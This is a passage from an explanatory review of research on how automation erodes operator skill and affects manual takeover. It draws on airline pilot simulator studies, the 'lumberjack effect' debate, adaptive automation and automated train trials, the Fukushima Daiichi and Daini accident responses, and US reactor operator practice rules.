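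Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but many went on following the faulty instrument. The airspeed fault resembled the one on flight 447, except that all the readings were wrong in the same way, so pilots could not detect the fault by comparing them. Fourteen of the sixteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of them went on to set off the warning between four and thirteen times. The pilots also had less help than on a real flight, because the second pilot worked for the researchers and carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

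About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they let their attention drift. One session with sixteen people can't establish this, though it is plausible. Someone who finds it hard to concentrate may daydream and make mistakes without having lost any skill.

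These results seem to conflict with those of Ebbatson and Haslbeck, who found that steering suffers without practice, but much of the conflict comes from what each measured. Ebbatson and Haslbeck recorded small differences in precision, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so a pilot could be rusty and still stay within their limits. All sixteen of the 747 pilots had also thoroughly learned to fly without a flight director before relying on one. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who never get that grounding, just as Bainbridge worried that the next generation of plant operators would lack a similar grounding.

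None of the studies of automated cockpits followed the same pilots as their use of automation changed. Ebbatson notes this about his own work and suggests testing pilots repeatedly as they move from manual to highly automated aircraft. Without such a study, skill may be partly the cause of practice rather than the result. How often pilots fly by hand depends partly on routes and weather but also on choice, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more. This is less of a problem for the comparison of fleets, where the type of route largely determined the number of landings. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group and no record of how well their pilots had navigated earlier in their careers. The 1971 experiment tested the same people twice, but they had stopped flying altogether. Together, the studies are good evidence that lack of practice weakens skill, but they don't establish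 how much of the loss is due to automation or how much practice would prevent it.

### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

Seven of the sixteen 747 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's training. They handled the three faults no better than the other nine. An earlier experiment by Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, suggests a reason. They gave eighteen Boeing 747 pilots a set of emergencies, including a stall and wind shear, in the form the pilots knew from training. All eighteen responded correctly to every emergency, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

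The same pilots had shown that they knew the right responses and could carry them out. A rehearsed test measures little else, because a pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail doesn't have to notice the failure or work out what it is. In a real failure he must do both before he can choose among the responses he knows, often while busy with something else, and the signs may not look like those in the simulator. Geven argues that recognising an emergency in its various forms is a skill that people have to learn, and that routine drills leave it out. A perfect score on a rehearsed test is therefore no evidence that a pilot has this skill. The co-pilots of flight 447 had also rehearsed the procedure they needed.

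The pilots in that experiment faced surprise and unfamiliar signs together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Being startled seems to slow people down. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more startled by simulated events responded more slowly to sounds in a second task. However, the scenarios that caused more startle did not reliably produce slower responses, perhaps because differences in workload mattered more.

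Unpredictable training may help pilots handle situations they did not anticipate. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO gave twenty airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to another. The other ten practised the same types of failure in a mixed order, with varied timing and side affected, and did not know which to expect. This second group took longer to name the faults during practice, so an instructor might have thought they were the weaker pilots.

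All twenty then took off from an unfamiliar airfield. The right engine lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Uneven thrust makes an aircraft roll and turn towards the weaker engine, and the controls counter this less effectively as the aircraft slows to land. None of the pilots had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots from the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to roll inputs, which made the problem worse.

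The pilots with unpredictable practice seem to have learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, rather than how to deal with surprise in general. The two groups did not differ significantly in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised. The groups were small, and the main test came soon after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Still, the result supports part of Bainbridge's argument for teaching general strategies. When the results were published in 2018, training in startle and surprise was about to become mandatory for airline pilots.

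### Rules and guidance on practice

Regulators have mostly relied on encouragement to get pilots to practice flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include manual flight in training and in normal operations. A working group from government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. According to Gan and Gan, the Inspector General also found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots fly by hand. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its 2013 encouragement had worked.

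US regulations require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. This minimum is low. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck's sample, who were the less accurate group, averaged two to four landings a month, so they would typically have made at least twice the required number. The rule also does not require any minimum time flying by hand, so a pilot can meet it while the autopilot flies most of every approach. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an annual operating test.

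In 2022 the FAA issued longer guidance on managing the flight path. It recommends that pilots get more opportunities to fly manually and that automation policies not be too prescriptive, according to *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report from the aviation training publisher Halldale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (revised June 2025) encourages airlines to include manual flight in training and, "when feasible", in normal flights. But it advises them first to assess carefully when pilots may practise, considering weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. None of this is mandatory, and EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive. European airlines' policies still range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing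 to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

This caution reflects a conflict. Pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed described hand-flying as a "catch 22", because switching the automation off gave them more work and might take them outside the permitted limits, but leaving it on might let their skills decay.

Monitoring can make pilots still less willing to practise. EASA advises airlines to check the effects of manual flying with flight data monitoring, which picks out unusual deviations in recorded flights. But in a survey of about two dozen airlines that Halldale reported in December 2025, training managers and chief pilots said that fear of showing up in this data kept pilots from flying by hand, though their account of pilots' fears is second-hand. They also said that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on normal flights, and 30 per cent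 admitted that they knew little about their pilots' proficiency in it. The Inspector General's report had found the same gap in the FAA's knowledge nine years earlier.

In November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, gave private pilots a similar warning about crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The committee estimates that general aviation has about 40 such crashes a year, roughly half of them fatal. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the committee's finding that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute. An autopilot that holds height and heading can also hide ice build-up or a fuel imbalance, much as Bainbridge described automatic controllers hiding faults in a plant. The committee recommends regular hand-flying, but Walsh does not say how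 many of the crashes involved automation.

Most of this guidance concerns manual control, the skill that Casner and colleagues found pilots retained best. They also recommended more practice in navigation and in diagnosing instrument faults, and thought computer-based simulators might be enough for this. They doubted that flying by hand while following the flight director maintains a pilot's skill at reading instruments. Eleven of their sixteen pilots practised that way at least sometimes.

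## Experiments on whether more automation makes takeover worse

The 747 pilots had the most trouble with navigation, which the flight computer normally does almost entirely. Many researchers would expect this. They predict that as a machine does more of a task, performance improves and the person's workload falls while the machine works, but the person loses situation awareness and performs worse if the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

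The hypothesis is that the more a system automates, the worse people do when they have to take over, which is a stronger claim than that automation makes takeover worse. If the hypothesis is right, a doctor who has been accepting a computer's recommended treatments will cope worse when the system breaks down than one who has only been getting suggested diagnoses. If takeover gets worse only beyond a certain level of automation, designers can automate up to that level without harming it.

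### Evidence from the laboratory

Endsley and Kiris published an early test in 1995. Students did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that could advise them or make the decisions itself, and had to continue alone when it broke down. Students who had left more to the system had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the breakdown. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because these students had been watching decisions instead of making them. Their results suggested that a medium level of automation was best, and this became common design advice.

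Later experiments disagreed, and most were too small to settle the matter. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time and runs from +1, if more automation always goes with a higher result, to −1, if it always goes with a lower one.

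| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages were all in the predicted direction, though the workload result was borderline. Five of the nine experiments that included a breakdown found that more automation made performance worse afterwards. Endsley and Kiris's experiment found one of the stronger effects, with a correlation of −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the breakdown.

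These correlations measure how consistently results fell as automation rose, but not how far they fell. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and the group with the most automation does significantly worse than the other two, which tie. Kendall's tau is then −0.82, whether the gap is one second or one minute.

Most of the harm seemed to appear when automation went from only gathering or analysing information to also recommending or choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions helps people keep track of a system. They advised designers who are worried about takeovers to leave people some part in deciding and acting. They did not endorse medium automation as a recipe,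 because every increase in automation seemed to do some harm.

The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them co-wrote the meta-analysis. The measure of situation awareness is also partly circular, because it counted some errors that people made when the automation was wrong, and lost awareness is supposed to explain such errors. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

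### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that these findings applied to experts doing complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported a test with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, manually in one condition and with a computer system doing progressively more of the work in three others. During the tests, a valve failed to close. More automation neither lowered the crews' workload nor made them worse at handling the fault. Contrary to the hypothesis, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation.

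The data date from 2002. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already presented them along with three other studies in nuclear simulators. In one of these, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. This is weak evidence about control room crews, because the participants were mostly engineers working alone and did not have to use the system.

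In another study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers expected to find operators out of the loop. They found 17 probable episodes of this in the performance data, videos and interviews, but after experts examined them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

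The remaining study, from 1998, raises a more basic problem. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to score six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. They suspected that the degree of automation can't be separated from the task in a working plant, because the two change together. This is a good reason not to compare whole scenarios on a single scale, but a weaker objection to comparing versions of one tool, as they did with the procedure system.

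Jamieson and Skraaning also compared their two procedure experiments with four studies from the meta-analysis that had used pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel. None of the results they listed showed worse performance after a breakdown. However, they listed only routine performance for a study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder. The meta-analysis cites that study as an example of automation helping when it is right and hurting when it fails. An experiment by Tao on emergency procedures for nuclear plants also fits the hypothesis better, because greater automation improved performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness.

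The dispute matters because designers rely on this research. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning asked why design guidance was still based on a model with such doubtful predictive value.

### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the hypothesis is about what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the simulator a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. More automation may well help a crew deal with a sticking valve, so there was little reason to expect it to worsen the crew's performance.

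They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings mattered at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. In their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which supported the hypothesis, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion.

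The objection about the valve seems to defeat the claim that this experiment refutes the lumberjack effect. The result still bears on takeovers, because Bainbridge worried about faults in the plant as well as in the controller, and here more automation did not make crews measurably worse at handling a plant fault. Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about experts, and Wickens and his colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. In a better test, licensed crews would use the procedure system at several degrees of automation until it skipped a step or shut down.

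### Catching what the automation misses

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, did make the automation itself fail, though they tested students. The 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to stop aircraft from coming too close to one another. For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts without warning.

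Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the automation missed, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they caught. The delay could be harmless or disastrous, depending on how far apart the aircraft are.

The comparison spans the boundary that the meta-analysis identified between analysing information and acting on it. But lost awareness, which Griffiths and colleagues did not measure, may not fully explain the delay. Students with the lower degree of automation also raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, so some of their speed may have come from a greater readiness to intervene (a looser criterion, in signal detection terms).

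Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on scales from 1 to 10. Across both groups, the odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point a student's workload rose above his or her own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for a one-point rise in fatigue. A one-point rise in trust multiplied the odds by 1.36. Engagement did not predict performance overall, but more engaged students responded faster with the higher degree of automation.

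The finding on trust is surprising if trust makes people check less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the automation more had learned to predict what it would do. But in an earlier experiment with the same highly automated version, Griffiths found that students responded more slowly as their trust rose, and that workload made no difference. The new experiment reproduced neither result. It is evidently hard to predict from a few ratings whether someone is about to perform badly in a takeover.

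### Who decides when control changes hands

Designers of adaptive automation would like to make that prediction. An adaptive system gives a person more help when she is overloaded and returns tasks to her when she has too little to do, so it creates handoffs in both directions. Designers must decide whether the system may impose these handoffs and how much it should explain. Presentation slides from NASA propose transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why, as a way to improve takeovers without losing the benefits of automation. The slides include the question of whether this would be a "free lunch".

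*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices on 24 US Army aviators. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A computer model estimated workload from the demands of the tasks. When the estimated workload was too high or too low, the system either suggested a handoff, which the aviator could ignore, or made the handoff automatically. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for a handoff.

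The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked about the current state of the tasks (perception), their wider context (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra panel, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| No extra panel, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
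| Extra panel, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Extra panel, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs, but one comprehension question was which tasks the system had recently automated, which should be easy to remember for people who flipped the switches themselves. Perception was slightly better with forced handoffs. Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handoffs improved trust, mainly because aviators spent less time looking at tasks they had handed over. Among the individual measures, only the time spent looking at the automated fuel task differed significantly.

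Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and, in busy phases of flight, displays without the extra panel. They write that the panel increased workload and reduced multitasking efficiency and projection. Their averages don't support the advice about displays. Projection was higher with the panel, and multitasking efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 with it, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 without it. The aviators rated their workload almost the same in all four conditions. Unless the averages are wrong, the experiment doesn't provide evidence against transparency.

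The advice on handoffs applies to planned handoffs. The automation performed its tasks imperfectly throughout, but the researchers did not test a takeover after a breakdown. Voluntary handoffs also require time and a system that still works, which the crew of flight 447 did not have. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies, with the system clearly explaining them.

### Automated trains and the people who direct them

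Experiments like these have one person do the task that the machine takes over or hands back, but on a railway, automating one person's job also changes the work of others. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examined a form of automatic train operation (ATO) in which a computer drives between stations while the driver stays in the cab, supervises and takes over if necessary. Because a train can stop more safely than an aircraft, the design has the emergency brakes come on if the system fails or the train enters an area where ATO can't operate, and the driver does not take over.

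Researchers simulated the Dutch railway line between Hoofddorp and Weesp, which includes Schiphol Airport station. The participants were seven drivers, thirteen traffic controllers (who set routes) and six network controllers (who reschedule and cancel trains). They worked through a set of delays and a larger disruption, first with today's trains and then with every train automated.

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, automation reduces workload. In the scenario with delays, however, the traffic controllers' average workload rating rose with automation from 2.8 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3. The drivers' ratings hardly changed. In the disruption scenario, the rise for controllers was smaller and not statistically significant. All participants had already seen the same scenarios with ordinary trains and said that this made the automated sessions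 easier, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the increase. Software faults and an unfamiliar stretch of line may have contributed.

The controllers blamed a mismatch with their procedures. At present, Dutch traffic controllers deal with a delay locally, without changing the planned times. Automated trains follow the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan to resolve a delay. The trains also ran to the second, while the controllers planned in minutes. The controllers judged the system unacceptable for real operations in its current form. Across all three jobs, average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day.

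The drivers expected boredom, reduced attention and loss of skill. Some wanted the display to show what the system was about to do, such as when it would brake, because they thought they could be blamed for its mistakes. An analysis of drivers' tasks on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, which also drew on earlier research, identified similar risks, including slower reactions to failures. These forecasts are reasonable, but the simulation did not test them, because it included no emergency and technical problems prevented Dressler and colleagues from analysing performance.

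## Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: working without instruments or procedures

In the nuclear simulator experiments, crews had working gauges and faced faults that researchers had chosen. On 11 March 2011, the crew of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, lost most of their gauges, controls and lights within about fifteen minutes. The reactor's cooling had also stopped, but nothing in the control room showed it. For about eight hours, the managers running the emergency response believed the cooling was still working. The fuel in Unit 1 melted, followed by the fuel in Units 2 and 3 over the following days.

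### From a normal shutdown to a dark control room

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Sensors detected the shaking, and the control rods went in automatically, stopping the nuclear reaction. Fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactor still needed cooling. The earthquake had cut off the plant's outside power, but diesel generators started by themselves. The crew expected to cool the reactor by following their procedures.

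The chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from a Japanese government committee's interim report, reconstructs the actions of the crew at the plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran. When a fire alarm sounded after the earthquake, the shift supervisor remembered that dust had set off the alarms at another TEPCO plant in 2007. He also knew that nobody could turn this alarm off during a real fire, so when he managed to turn it off, he concluded that there was no fire.

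The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27. About ten minutes later a second wave, 14 to 15 metres high at its furthest point inland, came over barriers meant for 5.5 metres, according to a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Seawater flooded the generators, the switchboards and the batteries that powered the instruments. The alarms stopped. In the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared, only the emergency lights on Unit 1's side stayed on. By 15:50 nobody could read the water level in the reactor.

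The crew read their emergency procedures by torchlight. The people who wrote them had assumed that the gauges and control panel would work, and had not considered a tsunami or the loss of both generator and battery power. This was an unstructured emergency, and the crew had to infer the state of the reactor from very little information.

### The isolation condenser and its valves

At this stage, the crew was relying on the isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pumps. Steam from the reactor enters tubes submerged in a tank of cooler water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank boils, and its steam escapes through two vents in the building's wall. Estimates of how long the water in the tanks would last range from six to eight hours.

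Unit 1 had two such loops, and both started automatically six minutes after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor so fast that the crew stopped them at about 15:03 to keep the cooling rate within a limit of 55°C an hour. The crew then used one loop, starting and stopping it three times with a single valve. This followed the standard procedure. But when the power failed, nobody could remember whether that valve was open or closed.

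Each loop had four motor-driven valves, two inside the reactor's containment vessel and two outside. A broken pipe would let radioactive steam escape, so the designers had added a circuit that detected a break and closed the valves. The circuit signaled a break by losing its current, so the valves would also close if the circuit itself failed, an arrangement engineers call fail-safe. When the flood cut off the battery power, the current stopped and the valves began to close, which would have contained a leak but also shut off the cooling.

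The valves needed electricity to close and took 20 to 30 seconds to do so, so how far each one moved depended on which power supply failed first. TEPCO's later tests showed that the inner valves were partly open but did not establish how far. Seven months after the accident, the tank of the loop that the crew had used was still about 65 per cent full, although nobody had refilled it. The condenser can therefore have done very little cooling after the tsunami.

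The two investigations explain the loss of cooling differently. The IAEA attributes it to the crew having stopped the condenser in the normal way just before the tsunami. The Japanese committee also infers that the valve the crew used was closed when the tsunami hit, because the reactor pressure had just begun to rise, but it gives more weight to the fail-safe closure of the inner valves. The explanations are compatible. The valve the crew had closed stopped the flow at first, and they could not reopen it from the control panel without battery power. When they later reopened it, the inner valves were probably letting almost nothing through.

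### Why nobody could tell

This failure was silent because the lamps that would have shown the valves closing had also lost power. The committee found that nobody on the shift had operated the isolation condenser before that day or had training that would have helped them judge its condition. Some had heard from older colleagues that when the condenser worked, steam shot out of the vents with a roar and bluish flashes of static electricity. For more than two hours nobody thought to look for the steam, and when they did, they looked from an emergency door where they could not see the vents.

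Even so, the crew were working towards the right answer. At 16:42 a water-level gauge briefly started working again and showed that the level was falling. A working condenser should have prevented that, so they began preparing another way to get water into the reactor.

At 18:18 some of the valve lamps came back on, perhaps because a wet battery had dried out, and showed that both outer valves of the loop were closed. The crew had been using only one of these and had left the other open, so they reasoned that the fail-safe circuit must have closed it, and probably the inner valves too. They opened both outer valves and saw a little steam above the building, which soon stopped. They closed one valve again at 18:25 because they feared that the tank was short of water and that the hot pipes might break. They reopened it at 21:30, after reading that the tank could last for hours. The committee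 thought the 18:25 decision rather late but reasonable, and believed that it made almost no difference to the reactor.

The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, led the plant's emergency centre, which was in a separate building. His staff received most of the same evidence by telephone and interpreted it differently.

| Time | Evidence | Response in the emergency centre |
|---|---|---|
| 16:42–16:56 | The water level falls 60 cm, then drops off the gauge's scale. | Engineers calculate that the fuel will start to be exposed in about an hour. Nobody connects this with the condenser. |
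| 17:50 | Crew members find raised radiation at the door of the reactor building. | Nobody suggests that the condenser might have failed. |
| 18:18 | The crew report opening two condenser valves. | Staff conclude that the condenser is running. Nobody asks how long the valves had been closed. |
| 21:19 | A restored gauge shows water 20 cm above the fuel. | Staff take this as a sign that the condenser is still working. |
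| 21:51 | Radiation rises inside the reactor building. | Yoshida bans entry. Staff begin to doubt the condenser. |
| 23:50 | Pressure in the containment is above its permitted maximum. | Yoshida realises that the condenser is not working. |

A misunderstood telephone call was part of the problem. The shift supervisor said he had reported weak steam and a possible shortage of water in the condenser's tank, but did not remember saying outright that the crew had shut the condenser down. The man who took the call thought that the condenser had started and that the crew only needed to top up its tank.

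The staff also failed to use what they knew. When the committee later asked people at TEPCO whether valves of this kind close or stay open when the power fails, all of them answered that they close. On the night, nobody in the emergency centre or at headquarters in Tokyo raised the possibility that the valves had closed. Similarly, the 747 pilots in Casner's experiment knew the right responses but struggled to recognise when to use them. Yoshida's staff were also dealing with six reactors, and had trained with a computer display of plant data, which had now lost power. The committee acknowledged that the errors were obvious in hindsight.

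The gauge reading at 21:19 is the clearest example of a reading that people should have doubted. No water had entered the reactor for more than five hours, and the engineers had calculated that the fuel would start to be uncovered at about 18:15. The gauge compared the reactor's water level with a reference column of water, and the IAEA notes that the reading may be too high if heat evaporates this column. Yoshida had already been reassured by a gauge that afternoon. He reported the loss of emergency cooling to the authorities at 16:45 but withdrew the report ten minutes later because the water gauge was working again, even though the level was falling.

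### Improvised power, water and venting

The plant kept no spare batteries for the gauges. By late afternoon workers had collected four 6-volt batteries from contractors' offices and two 12-volt batteries from buses. They later used a small generator meant for temporary lighting to power the containment pressure gauge, which showed a dangerous pressure.

Getting water into the reactor was harder. At about 17:30 crew members waded into a flooded basement and got a diesel fire pump to start, but the pipes were not ready, so they took turns holding its switch in the "stop" position until 20:50 while others opened valves by hand in the reactor and turbine buildings. The valves were hard to find and stiff to turn, and at one point the crew had the wrong key to a door. The pump still could not force water in because the reactor's pressure was about ten times what the pump could produce. Lowering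 the pressure meant opening relief valves, which needed 120 volts from batteries that nobody had collected.

Yoshida had asked his staff at 17:12 to consider using fire engines as well. His centre had twelve teams, each with defined duties, and none thought the job was theirs. Nobody began to look for the inlet in the turbine building wall until about 02:00. It was behind a shutter frame bent by the tsunami, and the searchers found it only with the help of a man who had worked on its installation. No TEPCO employee at the plant could operate a fire engine, so contractors did it in rising radiation, outside the terms of their contract. The first water went in at about 04:00. By then the reactor's pressure had fallen without anyone lowering it, probably because the melting core had opened a leak. The committee dates regular injection from 05:46, more than 14 hours after the power failed. Injection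 was possible because the crew had opened the valves the evening before, since radiation would later have kept the crew out of the building.

Steam was also building up in the containment vessel. Venting it would release radioactive gas but might keep the vessel from bursting. The procedure called for opening valves with buttons in the control room, but the buttons no longer worked. Staff entered an office building closed because of earthquake damage to find drawings showing whether one of the valves could be turned by hand. They calculated that a worker could spend at most about 17 minutes near the valves. Yoshida ordered preparations just after midnight, and the teams set out at about 09:00, once a nearby town had been evacuated. According to the IAEA, venting took 14.5 hours from the order to completion, because compressed air was lacking and there was radiation where workers had to operate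 the valves by hand. At 15:36, about an hour after the pressure fell, an explosion wrecked the upper part of the reactor building and damaged the hoses and cables that workers had just laid.

An earlier diagnosis might not have saved the reactor. The crew took more than two hours to open the valves for the fire pump. If they had started at 15:50, they would have finished at about the time the engineers expected the fuel to be uncovered, and they would still have needed the batteries. The committee thought faster action could have slowed the damage and reduced the release of radioactive material, but would not say whether it could have prevented the damage.

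Even without a control panel, the crew found a way that night to check whether Unit 2's cooling system was working. This system differed from Unit 1's in that the reactor's own steam drove a pump, and Yoshida's staff had spent the evening fearing that it had failed. Crew members went into the flooded pump room in rubber boots and heard a faint metallic sound, but they could not tell from it whether the pump was running. They then read two pressure gauges on different floors of the building. The pressure was 6.0 megapascals at the pump's outlet and 5.6 in the reactor. Because the outlet pressure was higher, they concluded that the pump was running. Yoshida could then give priority to venting Unit 1.

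### Fukushima Daini: power, cables and priorities

TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, had four reactors at full power when the earthquake struck. The tsunami was up to 15 metres high there too, yet all four reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March. Naohiro Masuda, the site superintendent, described the response in a set of slides, *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima* (2014).

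The most important difference was electricity. At least one of the three main emergency switchboards still worked at every reactor, and all three did at Units 2, 3 and 4, so the crews could read their gauges and operate their valves. At Unit 1 they began lowering the reactor's pressure about twenty minutes after the tsunami, and they kept water going in with one pump after another. Three of the four reactors had lost the equipment by the shore that passed their heat to the sea, and heat was building up in their containments. Because they still had cooling water, the staff had a couple of days to fix the problem.

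Teams went out in the dark, during tsunami warnings, to find out what still worked. Only one of the eight heat exchanger buildings, which belonged to Unit 3, had escaped damage. Some staff wanted to share its power supply with the other reactors. Masuda refused because overloading it could have endangered the one safe reactor, according to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, an article on nippon.com. He had them bring power from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away. His slides also list the Unit 3 building and mobile generators as power sources, so he evidently did not forbid all use of that building's supply. About 200 people laid 9 kilometres of cable within a day, a job that would normally take 20 people more than a month. The cable weighed about 45 tonnes, at roughly 5 kilograms a metre. Replacement motors came by military aircraft and by truck.

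Daini still had some power, which explains most of the difference between the two plants in the first hours. The crew of Daiichi Unit 1 had perhaps two and a half hours before the water fell below the top of the fuel, and they had no gauges during that time. Good organization would not have helped Daini's crews much in the same position. The other reactors at Daiichi, which had the same management, also suggest that power mattered most. Unit 6 kept one working generator and later shared it with Unit 5. Both reactors survived, although they had been shut down for maintenance and were producing much less heat. Unit 3 kept only its batteries, and its fuel melted too after its cooling stopped at about 35 hours.

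Skill mattered more at Daini once the power had given the staff some time. If the cables and motors had arrived too late, the containments would have kept heating up. Masuda had to choose which equipment to repair first, protect what was still working, and give each group a clear goal. He sent people with operating experience from his emergency centre to the control rooms to handle communication, which left the crews free to run the reactors. At Daiichi, a misunderstood telephone call had left the emergency centre and the control room with different beliefs about the condenser. Masuda also advises leaders to pay attention to what they don't know as well as what they do. He is describing his own command, and the slides can't show how a less able leader would have managed with the same equipment.

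Daini's staff had gaps in their skills too. Maintenance contractors could not reach the site, so TEPCO's own employees did most of the repairs. Masuda concluded that employees needed to be able to operate heavy machinery and judge whether damaged equipment was usable. TEPCO later set up teams to replace motors, repair pumps, connect cables and clear debris. Each team trained once or twice a month.

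### US practice rules for reactor operators

In the United States, the NRC requires operators to keep in practice, whereas aviation regulators mostly just encourage pilots to practise hand-flying. To keep a licence active, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (10 CFR 55.53). Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed operator before returning to duty, including a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

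A second rule, 10 CFR 55.59, requires continuous retraining in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. It also lists events for operators to practise, on a simulator if they can't at the plant. They must practise some every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They must practise others every two years, including failed nuclear instruments and a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant can depart from this list if the NRC approves a programme based on a systematic analysis of the operators' work.

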